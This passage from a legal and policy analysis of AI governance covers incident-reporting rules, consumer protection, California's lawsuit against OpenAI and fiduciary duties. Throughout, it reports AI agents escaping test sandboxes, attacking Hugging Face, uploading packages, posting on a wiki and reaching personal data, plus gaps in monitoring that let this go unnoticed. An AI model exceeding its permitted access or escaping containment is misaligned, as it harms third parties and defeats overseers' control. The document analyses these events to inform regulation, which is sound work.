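California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law, but New York's has a shorter deadline and larger penalties for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

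| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, with a definition close to California's | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
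| EU, AI Act | Serious incident, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, Code of Practice | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None of its own, but the Act's penalties apply |

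For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. The Code is the only one of the four that sets a specific deadline for reporting a cyberattack in which nobody gets hurt. On July 20, OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, so if the attack counted as a serious breach, the Code gave OpenAI until about July 25 to make a first report.

All these deadlines run from when the company learns or decides that something has happened. OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing 22 days after its June alert, and that delay would not have breached any of the deadlines. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI asked California for, would address such delays better than a shorter deadline.

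### Whether EU duties reach unreleased models

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during tests. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

There are good arguments the other way. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Under Commission guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and includes later versions the company builds from it. A test version of a model already on sale could therefore fall under the Act. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers had planned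 trials in mind, and it is unclear whether an escaped agent counts as one.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It notes that OpenAI did disclose the incident to the AI Office. Whether an incident is reportable may depend partly on which models take part. A small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had started releasing GPT-5.6 in June. A similar attack by a new model with no version on the market would be much easier to describe as research that the Act excludes. That would be a strange result, because outsiders know least about such models.

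The Commission may soon have to take a position. Euronews reported in October that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would give the companies a strong reason to raise the research exclusion, though opening one would not mean that either had broken the law. The Commission gained its power to fine these providers only on August 2, 2026, after the attack, so OpenAI could have another defence.

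### Whether binding promises reward vague ones

Suppose a developer, Rowan, promises that outsiders will test every model for at least ten working days before release, while its rival Aspen promises only that it may seek outside advice. Both are in a hurry, so Rowan gives its testers eight days and Aspen doesn't hire any. Under SB 53, Rowan has broken its framework and Aspen has complied, although Rowan was more careful. This gives Rowan a reason to make its promises as vague as Aspen's.

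OpenAI's framework is already a lot like Aspen's. It says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so OpenAI could comply without consulting anyone. OpenAI describes the document as focused on specific regulatory obligations and keeps its broader approach in the Preparedness Framework. This arrangement, which Anthropic also uses, lets a company keep its bold promises out of the document that can be enforced. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because a company that falsely claimed to be using a voluntary safeguard could still break the law if the safeguard concerned catastrophic risk.

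Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. On that view, even a vague framework is useful, since a company that breaks such an easy rule reveals a lot about itself. Publication also lets readers compare companies and think less of the evasive ones. But that comparison depends on readers noticing what a framework leaves out, and many won't.

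Lawmakers could set minimum content for safety frameworks. SB 53's list of ten subjects is a start, but a company can discuss all ten without committing to anything measurable. Specifying the tests in law would be risky because tests go out of date, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did. A better rule would require each company to name its tests, state what result would stop a release, and give a date for publishing the outcome, but let the company choose all three. A company could still set an absurdly lenient limit, but everyone could see it.

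The other remedy is outside verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. The report defends this flexibility by arguing that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, though waiting for certainty could leave people exposed. It says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and calls for a stronger system of evaluation. The report discloses that some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but those ties are relevant to its recommendation that companies be trusted with the design.

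SB 53 currently relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It doesn't require an audit or let the Office of Emergency Services inspect developers, and a company that used no outside assessors can comply by saying so. Adding third-party audits would take time because, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out when commenting on a federal plan proposed by OpenAI, they depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist.

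Auditors also need definite commitments to check. To judge whether OpenAI had used its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", an auditor would first have to decide what those words meant, and OpenAI could dispute the answer. Developers could write more precise commitments without new research, so California could require them in the next round of annual framework reviews.

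## Consumer protection: treating safety claims as promises to the public

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, but consumer protection law covers almost anything a company tells the public to sell something. Consumer protection law also applied to AI developers before any legislature had passed a law about them. The main US federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state has a similar law.

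### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a company says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that an express claim about a product is material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the claim. If a company addresses specialists, such as hospital IT staff, the FTC asks how a reasonable specialist would understand the claim.

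A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertises its model as resistant to hijacking without first testing that resistance breaks the law, even if later tests prove the claim true.

Unfairness doesn't depend on what the company said. Under a definition Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. A 1984 case involved International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap. The company knew this for years without giving owners an adequate warning. The FTC decided that this silence was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had not said anything that the silence made misleading.

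### Where puffery ends

Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact, and the law allows companies to use it. Suppose an invented developer, Willow, makes three statements, and threshold X is a score of 50% on a test of hacking ability.

| Statement | Could it mislead a reasonable customer? | Is it material? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority" | Probably not, because no single fact could prove it false | Too vague to say | Puffery |
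| "We test every model before release" | Yes, if Willow released even one model untested | Yes, under the FTC's presumption | Deceptive if false |
| "We will not release above threshold X" | Yes, if Willow never meant to keep the promise, or released a model scoring 60% while the promise was still on its website | Probably, for customers worried about attacks | Deceptive on those facts, but probably not if Willow openly withdrew the promise first |

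The second statement would still be misleading if Willow ran only a five-minute check on each model, because a reasonable customer would expect more than that from a "test". They would also assume that Willow had tested the version on sale. The threshold promise could mislead even if Willow kept it. If Willow knew its testers had barely tried to draw out the model's abilities, an accurate score of 45% would still give customers a false impression.

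In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, OpenAI had described safety as "core to our mission" and had run LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". A court could easily dismiss the first statement as puffery, but the second is a factual claim to parents deciding whether to let their children use the product. An investigator could check it by creating teen accounts and testing whether the protections ever switch off.

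### How privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC's enforcement of privacy policies is the best precedent for enforcing safety frameworks. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog told that history in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). In the 1990s most American websites had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy. Those that published one did so to reassure customers and to persuade lawmakers that regulation was unnecessary. Customers who tried to enforce the policies as contracts mostly failed, often because they could not show a loss. The FTC then began treating broken policies as deceptive practices. Nearly every company it accused settled, so courts rarely ruled on the FTC's theory, but lawyers studied the settlements as if they were precedents. Over time the FTC came to consider what customers would reasonably expect as well as a policy's literal wording.

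In 2002, the FTC accused Microsoft of exaggerating the security of Passport, its online login service, although the agency did not allege that anyone had broken in. By the same reasoning, a regulator could act against a developer that makes false statements about how it contains its AI agents, even if no agent has escaped. Like early privacy policies, safety frameworks were first written voluntarily by companies and describe work that outsiders cannot see.

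Materiality is harder to show, though. A privacy policy concerns the customer's own data, whereas a model drafts contracts equally well whether or not its developer tested it for biological weapons knowledge. A developer could therefore argue that customers would have bought the model anyway. This argument is weaker for claims about hacking and the control of agents, because the customer's own systems could be attacked. Businesses also routinely ask suppliers about security, and the FTC enforces privacy policies even though hardly anyone reads them.

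Consumer protection law is also harder to apply when a developer changes its framework. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. When a company drops a promise to pause, there is no comparable data for the old promise to protect. A customer who signed a three-year contract because of the promise might have a case, but one who signed up after Anthropic announced its February 2026 rewrite of the framework would not.

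Consumer protection law is better suited to claims about a product as it exists now. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score from a version it did not release, and software developers choosing a model would care about that score. Meta could reply that it had mentioned the experimental version, but the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, and small print often fails to correct a misleading headline.

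The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception offence, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money in court. But once a company has agreed to an order, breaking it can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of breaking it. The order also required outside privacy assessments every two years. One by PwC, covering 2015 to 2017, found Facebook's controls effective, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. A similar order against an AI developer would therefore need to let the assessor choose what to examine.

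### What regulators have done about AI claims

Regulators have already used these laws against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

| Company and regulator | What the company had claimed | What the regulator alleged | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its summaries of hospital patients' records had a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Explain how it calculates such figures or have an outside auditor support them, and warn hospitals of the product's limits |
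| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and flagged harmless school supplies | Stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2025) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | Pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence |
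| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Keep evidence for future claims and notify customers |

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Its claim of a severe error rate below one in 100,000 shows why asking for evidence works well as a remedy. To be 95% confident in that rate, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries, even if it found no severe errors. A hospital would have learned more by asking how many summaries Pieces had checked than from the advertised rate.

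All four cases ended in settlements, so they are weak evidence of how a judge would rule if a frontier developer contested a case. They also concern how well a product worked, which is easier to measure than whether a company properly supervised an experiment. Federal enforcement can change with politics. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. State attorneys general, however, don't need the FTC's permission to bring their own cases.

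### Kasky v. Nike and the free-speech objection

A developer accused of making misleading safety claims is likely to invoke the First Amendment. The amendment strongly protects political debate, even when speakers get things wrong, but does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. Safety frameworks and essays on AI risk can look like either political or commercial speech.

The leading California case began when critics accused Nike of mistreating workers in its Asian suppliers' factories. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that the defence contained false statements. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements counted as commercial speech. The majority considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the statements. Nike sold shoes, its audience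 included buyers, and it had made factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The court did not decide whether the claims were false. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on the constitutional question, and Nike then settled for $1.5 million.

Under the Kasky test, a system card is probably commercial speech, since it contains facts about a product and comes from the company selling it. A developer's statement that it monitors its agents is probably commercial speech too. An executive's essay about whether AI might destroy humanity looks more like political speech, unless it contains factual claims about the company's safeguards.

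The dissenting judges objected that Nike's critics could exaggerate freely while Nike risked a lawsuit for every mistake. After the ruling, Nike decided not to publish its 2002 corporate responsibility report, which is some evidence that the ruling made it less open. An AI developer might likewise publish less detailed system cards. California, at least, now requires large developers to publish frameworks and release reports, so they cannot stay completely silent, but they can still be vague. A sensible court or regulator would distinguish a false claim that monitoring was running from an honest estimate of risk that later proved wrong. It would also be more lenient with a company that corrected its own mistake.

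### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important test of these ideas so far is California's case over the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, announced a formal investigation of the attack. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that it was served on September 30.

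California Attorney General Bonta sued 47 days later, on November 16, in San Francisco Superior Court. In his office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties.

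The caption of the complaint cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53.

In the complaint, the Attorney General of California summarises the assurances he considers misleading. The wording below is the state's paraphrase, except for the detail about the Preparedness Framework, which comes from Headwaters Wire.

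| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for |
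| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | It used a flawed and exploitable test environment |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections that its released models have |

The allegation about monitoring looks strongest, because OpenAI has admitted to gaps in its monitoring of research tests. The allegation about removing protections is weaker, because developers have a good reason to switch off filters in hacking tests.

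Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A statement that it "works to" monitor models would promise only effort, while a statement that it monitors them continuously is a factual claim. The passage on continuous monitoring in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is worded as a factual claim, though OpenAI could dispute what it covers. The state would also have to persuade the court that the statements were likely to deceive people about something they cared about. It could point to businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their own systems. OpenAI could answer that someone paying for help with essays neither read nor cared about its test environments.

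The state's account of how OpenAI discovered the attack also needs checking. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in its August report that it detected the agents' activity itself on July 19, the day before it linked the agents to the attack. A judge might not care much about one day, but the difference affects how much credit OpenAI's monitoring deserves.

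California's case covers more than a single attack. The state says OpenAI told it privately that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than it had disclosed publicly. The complaint also cites thousands of packages that agents uploaded in May and June to RubyGems, a library of shared code, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The 80-plus cases may vary greatly in seriousness, and the total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI searched.

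Bonta wants an injunction, disgorgement (giving up money gained by breaking the law), an order to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, and the final penalty was about $302 million. If OpenAI's assurances reached a million Californians and the court counted each person reached as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The injunction could matter more than any fine, because a judge could order continuous monitoring and punish OpenAI for failing to provide it.

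OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. EconoTimes reported that he pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

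That reply does not answer the charge of deception. If other developers also lost control of their agents, they may deserve lawsuits too, but their failures would not make OpenAI's statements accurate. The independent review by METR and Redwood doesn't help OpenAI much either, because it did not cover the company's processes. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is a better argument against the state's choice of defendant, though OpenAI's agents were the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

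The two sides also disagree about the subpoena. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Companies often contest how much a subpoena covers, so an assessor should not treat this as proven stonewalling. If the state's description is accurate, though, it counts against OpenAI's candour, because an official with legal authority had asked directly.

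The court has not ruled on any of the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records and question executives under oath. That could reveal when OpenAI learned about the German wiki and who approved the restart of hacking tests on July 7.

### The suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) brought a much broader case in the same court. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models.

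The plaintiffs rely mainly on the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also list recent incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The case is unusual for consumer law because the plaintiffs believe the statements they quote. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. They argue that selling and improving something this dangerous without a reliable way to control it breaks the law, even if the seller is frank about the danger.

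The nonprofits face obstacles that Bonta does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can sometimes qualify by showing that it diverted staff and money to counter a threat to its mission, as the state's Supreme Court held in 2023. California courts also disagree about how to define an unfair practice in consumer cases, and they can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, as an order halting frontier AI development would on a very large scale. Even if the plaintiffs won, the order would not bind developers outside the case.

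If the suit succeeded, developers' lawyers would probably tell executives to stop talking about catastrophe. That would be a loss to the public, but not a good enough reason for courts to ignore the warnings. A company that knows its product is dangerous has more reason to take care than one that doesn't. Judges could discourage candour less by treating a company's warnings as evidence of what it knew, and punishing it only for how it acted on that knowledge.

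### What consumer law cannot reach

It is hard to accuse a company of deception about a subject it has never discussed. OpenAI had no general duty under consumer law to announce its agents' activity on the German wiki. It may have taken on a narrower duty on July 28, when it told the public that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. If it already knew about the wiki, a regulator could argue that this statement was a half-truth, accurate but misleading. Without such a statement, the regulator would have to prove unfairness, as the FTC did with the tractors, and that requires evidence of substantial injury.

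Investors have similar protection. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important falsehoods in its registration statement, and for omitting facts needed to keep the statement from being misleading. Investors who sue over it generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Developers therefore have a strong reason to be blunter with investors than with customers. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's amended registration statement of November 2026, in which the company warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An assessor should compare such passages with the company's marketing, because if a risk appears only in what the company tells investors, it knew about the risk and chose not to tell its customers.

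Consumer protection law also has a gap when customers never read a promise. A regulator can act on a false promise if it would have mattered to reasonable customers, but a private plaintiff in California who sues over a false statement must usually show that they relied on it. A customer who never opened a system card would struggle to show this, even if a promise on page 150 was plainly false. Kasky probably could not bring his case today, because he did not claim to have lost money by believing Nike.

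Consumer protection law gives the least help to people who never bought anything from the company. The wiki's moderator, for example, spent time deleting pages OpenAI's agents had posted, but OpenAI had not sold the moderator anything or misled them into doing that work. Unfairness law can sometimes protect such people. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, whose website let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts, although most of the victims had never used the site. But the FTC chooses which cases to bring, and any penalties Bonta wins will go to public funds. The Unfair Competition Law lets victims recover money a company took from them, but OpenAI took none from the moderator.

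## Fiduciary duties: who a developer would owe loyalty to

A developer can often comply with consumer protection law by saying little, but fiduciary law can require people to volunteer bad news. A fiduciary is someone entrusted with power over another person's interests and legally bound to act loyally and carefully for that person. Lawyers are fiduciaries for their clients, and trustees are fiduciaries for the people whose money they manage. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the law professor Daniel Solove quotes a 1928 ruling that holds a trustee to "something stricter than the morals of the market place".

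### When the law imposes these duties

Some relationships, such as a trustee's with a beneficiary, are always fiduciary. In other cases courts look at the facts, and are more likely to find a fiduciary duty if one person has entrusted another with power over their interests, depends on how the other uses it, and cannot effectively monitor them. Power alone does not create a fiduciary duty. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. On Lange's account, a fiduciary must also have undertaken, in words or by conduct, to act in the other person's interest.

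A fiduciary owes loyalty, care and candour. Loyalty means putting the other person's interests first in the matter they entrusted, and not profiting from the position without their informed consent. Care means making competent decisions on adequate information. A fiduciary owes candour to the person they act for, not to everyone affected. A fiduciary can breach loyalty without doing harm. In Lange's example, a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the investment does well.

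The conditions apply very differently to the people a developer affects.

| | Entrusted power | Dependence | Ability to monitor | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Yes, if they let an assistant advise them on their health or manage their money | Grows as they share more and use it for longer | Very little, since they cannot see how the company trains or adjusts it | Arguable for a long-term adviser or companion, weak for a single question |
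| Business customer | Yes, if an agent can spend its money or change its systems | Depends on how easily it can switch supplier | Some, through its own tests and any audit rights it negotiates | Usually only a contract, with a better argument where an agent acts for it |
| Member of the public who never used the product | None | They may suffer harm, but never chose to rely on the company | Almost none | No fiduciary relationship |

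The moderator of the German wiki belongs in the last row, so fiduciary law would probably provide no claim there either.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the law professor Jack Balkin argued for extending fiduciary duties to companies that hold personal data, as a way to protect privacy without violating free-speech rights. A doctor who reveals a patient's secrets cannot plead free speech, and Balkin thought the law could place similar limits on companies such as Facebook and Google. They would owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, and would have to bind anyone they shared the data with to the same duties. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a similar bill in 2018, but it did not become law.

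Khan and Pozen summarise their objections to the idea in *Symposium*, with Facebook as the main example. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay Facebook, it has little financial reason to put users first. Doctors need sensitive information to treat their patients, whereas Facebook collects personal data because it has chosen to make that a condition of using its network. Khan and Pozen also worry that the word "fiduciary" would make a harmful business model look respectable and draw support away from stronger measures against dominant companies. Other critics say that a duty of loyalty is too vague to guide a company's decisions.

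Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that fiduciary duties to users are compatible with the duties directors owe to shareholders. He added that the duties to users would change existing business models and that reformers should pursue them alongside antitrust law. Tuch gives the fullest answer on shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Directors must run a company within the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, they would have to comply even at a cost to shareholders. Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to many customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

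Tuch's argument refutes the claim that the two duties cannot legally coexist, but it doesn't remove the financial pressure. If the duty to users is vague, directors can choose the interpretation that costs shareholders least, and users will rarely have the information to challenge it. Tuch accepts that the model needs to define the extent of the duties more precisely.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog tried to supply that detail in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). Under their proposal, a company would owe a person this duty if it invited their trust, it controlled their data and online experience, and they exposed vulnerabilities to it. To the extent of that exposure, the company could not design its products or process data in ways that conflict with the person's best interests. Lawmakers could presume certain practices disloyal and require the company to prove otherwise. These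 presumptions largely answer the complaint about vagueness for practices that lawmakers can identify in advance, but less so when a product does something new.

Richards and Hartzog distinguish this duty from obedience. A lawyer generally has to follow a client's wishes, even unwise ones, but a trustee can pay for a teenager's education instead of the sports car the teenager wants. They prefer the trustee's version because most people online are at such a disadvantage. Applying it to an AI assistant would give the developer a lot of say over what is good for its users.

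### Loyalty and AI assistants

Some of Khan and Pozen's objections are weaker against AI assistants than against social networks. An assistant that gives medical advice needs medical information, and a subscriber pays for the assistant directly. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that Balkin's proposal failed because platforms lacked the defined purpose, delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires. AI advisers, therapists and companions invite all three. Marks would require the company that deploys such a system to owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on. The company could not take kickbacks or exploit users' emotional reliance, and it could not use its terms of service to avoid these duties.

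Lange would require more changes inside the company. A developer that profits from keeping people engaged and also controls how its assistant responds has a conflict of interest, even if nobody has been harmed. It should separate the teams that work on engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour, and let outsiders review the assistant's training. If it cannot keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, it must stop the activity that causes it. Lange's duty of care would also require developers to look for harms that users cannot see in their own conversations, such as a delusion that deepens over several months.

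Lange's version of candour covers changes to a product as well as its launch. After the companion app Replika changed its chatbot's behaviour without telling users, the share of mental-health-related posts in its user community rose roughly fivefold. Lange would require advance notice, reasons, and time to leave. Lange would also bar a developer from remaking an assistant to fit its own idea of what is good for existing users, even if that idea were correct. This limits the trustee-like power that Richards and Hartzog's approach might give developers. Lange allows changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse, but a developer could easily describe an unpopular commercial change as a safety measure.

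Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, focuses on how fiduciary duties would shape an assistant's design. An assistant advising on small-business loans would have to disclose if payday lenders funded its platform. It would also protect private information and put users' wellbeing ahead of engagement, but could still tell an adult about vaping. In response to the objection that a tool cannot owe duties, Erickson places them on the companies that design and deploy it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) likewise proposes requiring developers and providers to put users' interests first when handling users' information.

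Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf and requires them to be loyal in everything connected with the task. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, use agency law as a template for four duties on developers and deployers:

- They would disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions.
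- They would not steer users towards their own or partners' products in ways that materially harm users' interests. A travel-booking agent that hid cheaper rivals to a partner hotel would break this rule.
- They would use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

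Marks thinks courts can begin imposing fiduciary duties now, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of a case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think agency law will not reach developers without a statute, because it requires the user to control the agent directly. They want Congress to start with sectors such as health and finance. Both could be right, since a court can find a fiduciary relationship without finding an agency relationship. But no court had recognised an information fiduciary when LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* appeared, and Marks writes that the idea never took hold in law. A statute would define these duties more clearly for users and developers than years of lawsuits would.

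Genasci Smith and colleagues have the most workable proposal, because it covers only what an agent does with authority a user gave it. They recognise that private lawsuits would not enforce this duty well, since a user who paid $40 too much for a hotel may never find out and would be unlikely to sue if they did. They would therefore require companies to report harmful agent incidents to the Federal Trade Commission.

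### What a board must do with safety warnings

In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, but not to users. These include a duty to oversee the company, often named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors for referrals.

To show a breach of this duty, a shareholder must prove either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing serious problems to their attention, or that they had a system but consciously ignored its warnings. Both require proof of bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job, rather than honestly making a poor decision.

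*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the first route works. Three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the lawsuit, managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case continue because neither amounted to oversight by the board, and safe food was essential to a company that sold only ice cream.

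The 2021 *Boeing* decision involved both routes. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The judge found it plausible that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and that it then treated the crash as a public relations problem rather than a warning. The case settled before trial for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders bring such cases on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to pursue separate claims.

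The same steps apply to an AI developer whose staff warn that nobody is properly monitoring its agents, as two OpenAI employees did before the attack on Hugging Face. If the warning stopped with executives, the board's liability would depend on whether it had a system that should have brought such warnings to it. The executives could face a claim themselves, because a 2023 ruling involving McDonald's held that officers also have a duty of oversight. If the warning reached the board, its minutes would be important evidence of how the directors responded. They would probably be safe if they had questioned the staff and paid for more monitoring, even if the monitoring failed. They would be in more trouble if they understood that the tests were dangerous but discussed only the launch date.

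Shareholders would still face a difficult case. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, but the judge saw no bad faith, and the directors had not let the company break the law. California's SB 53 may help shareholders, because directors who knowingly let a large developer break its safety framework would be letting it break the law.

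Even a successful claim would address only harm to the company. If agents did $5 million of damage to a stranger who never found out who was responsible, the company might lose nothing, and its shareholders would have no loss to recover. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the directors had a duty to consider how Meta's conduct affected investors who also own shares in other companies. The judge, Laster, rejected this in 2024 because directors owe duties to their own corporation and to its shareholders as investors in that corporation. But he noted that Delaware law lets a company choose a different arrangement.

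### OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures

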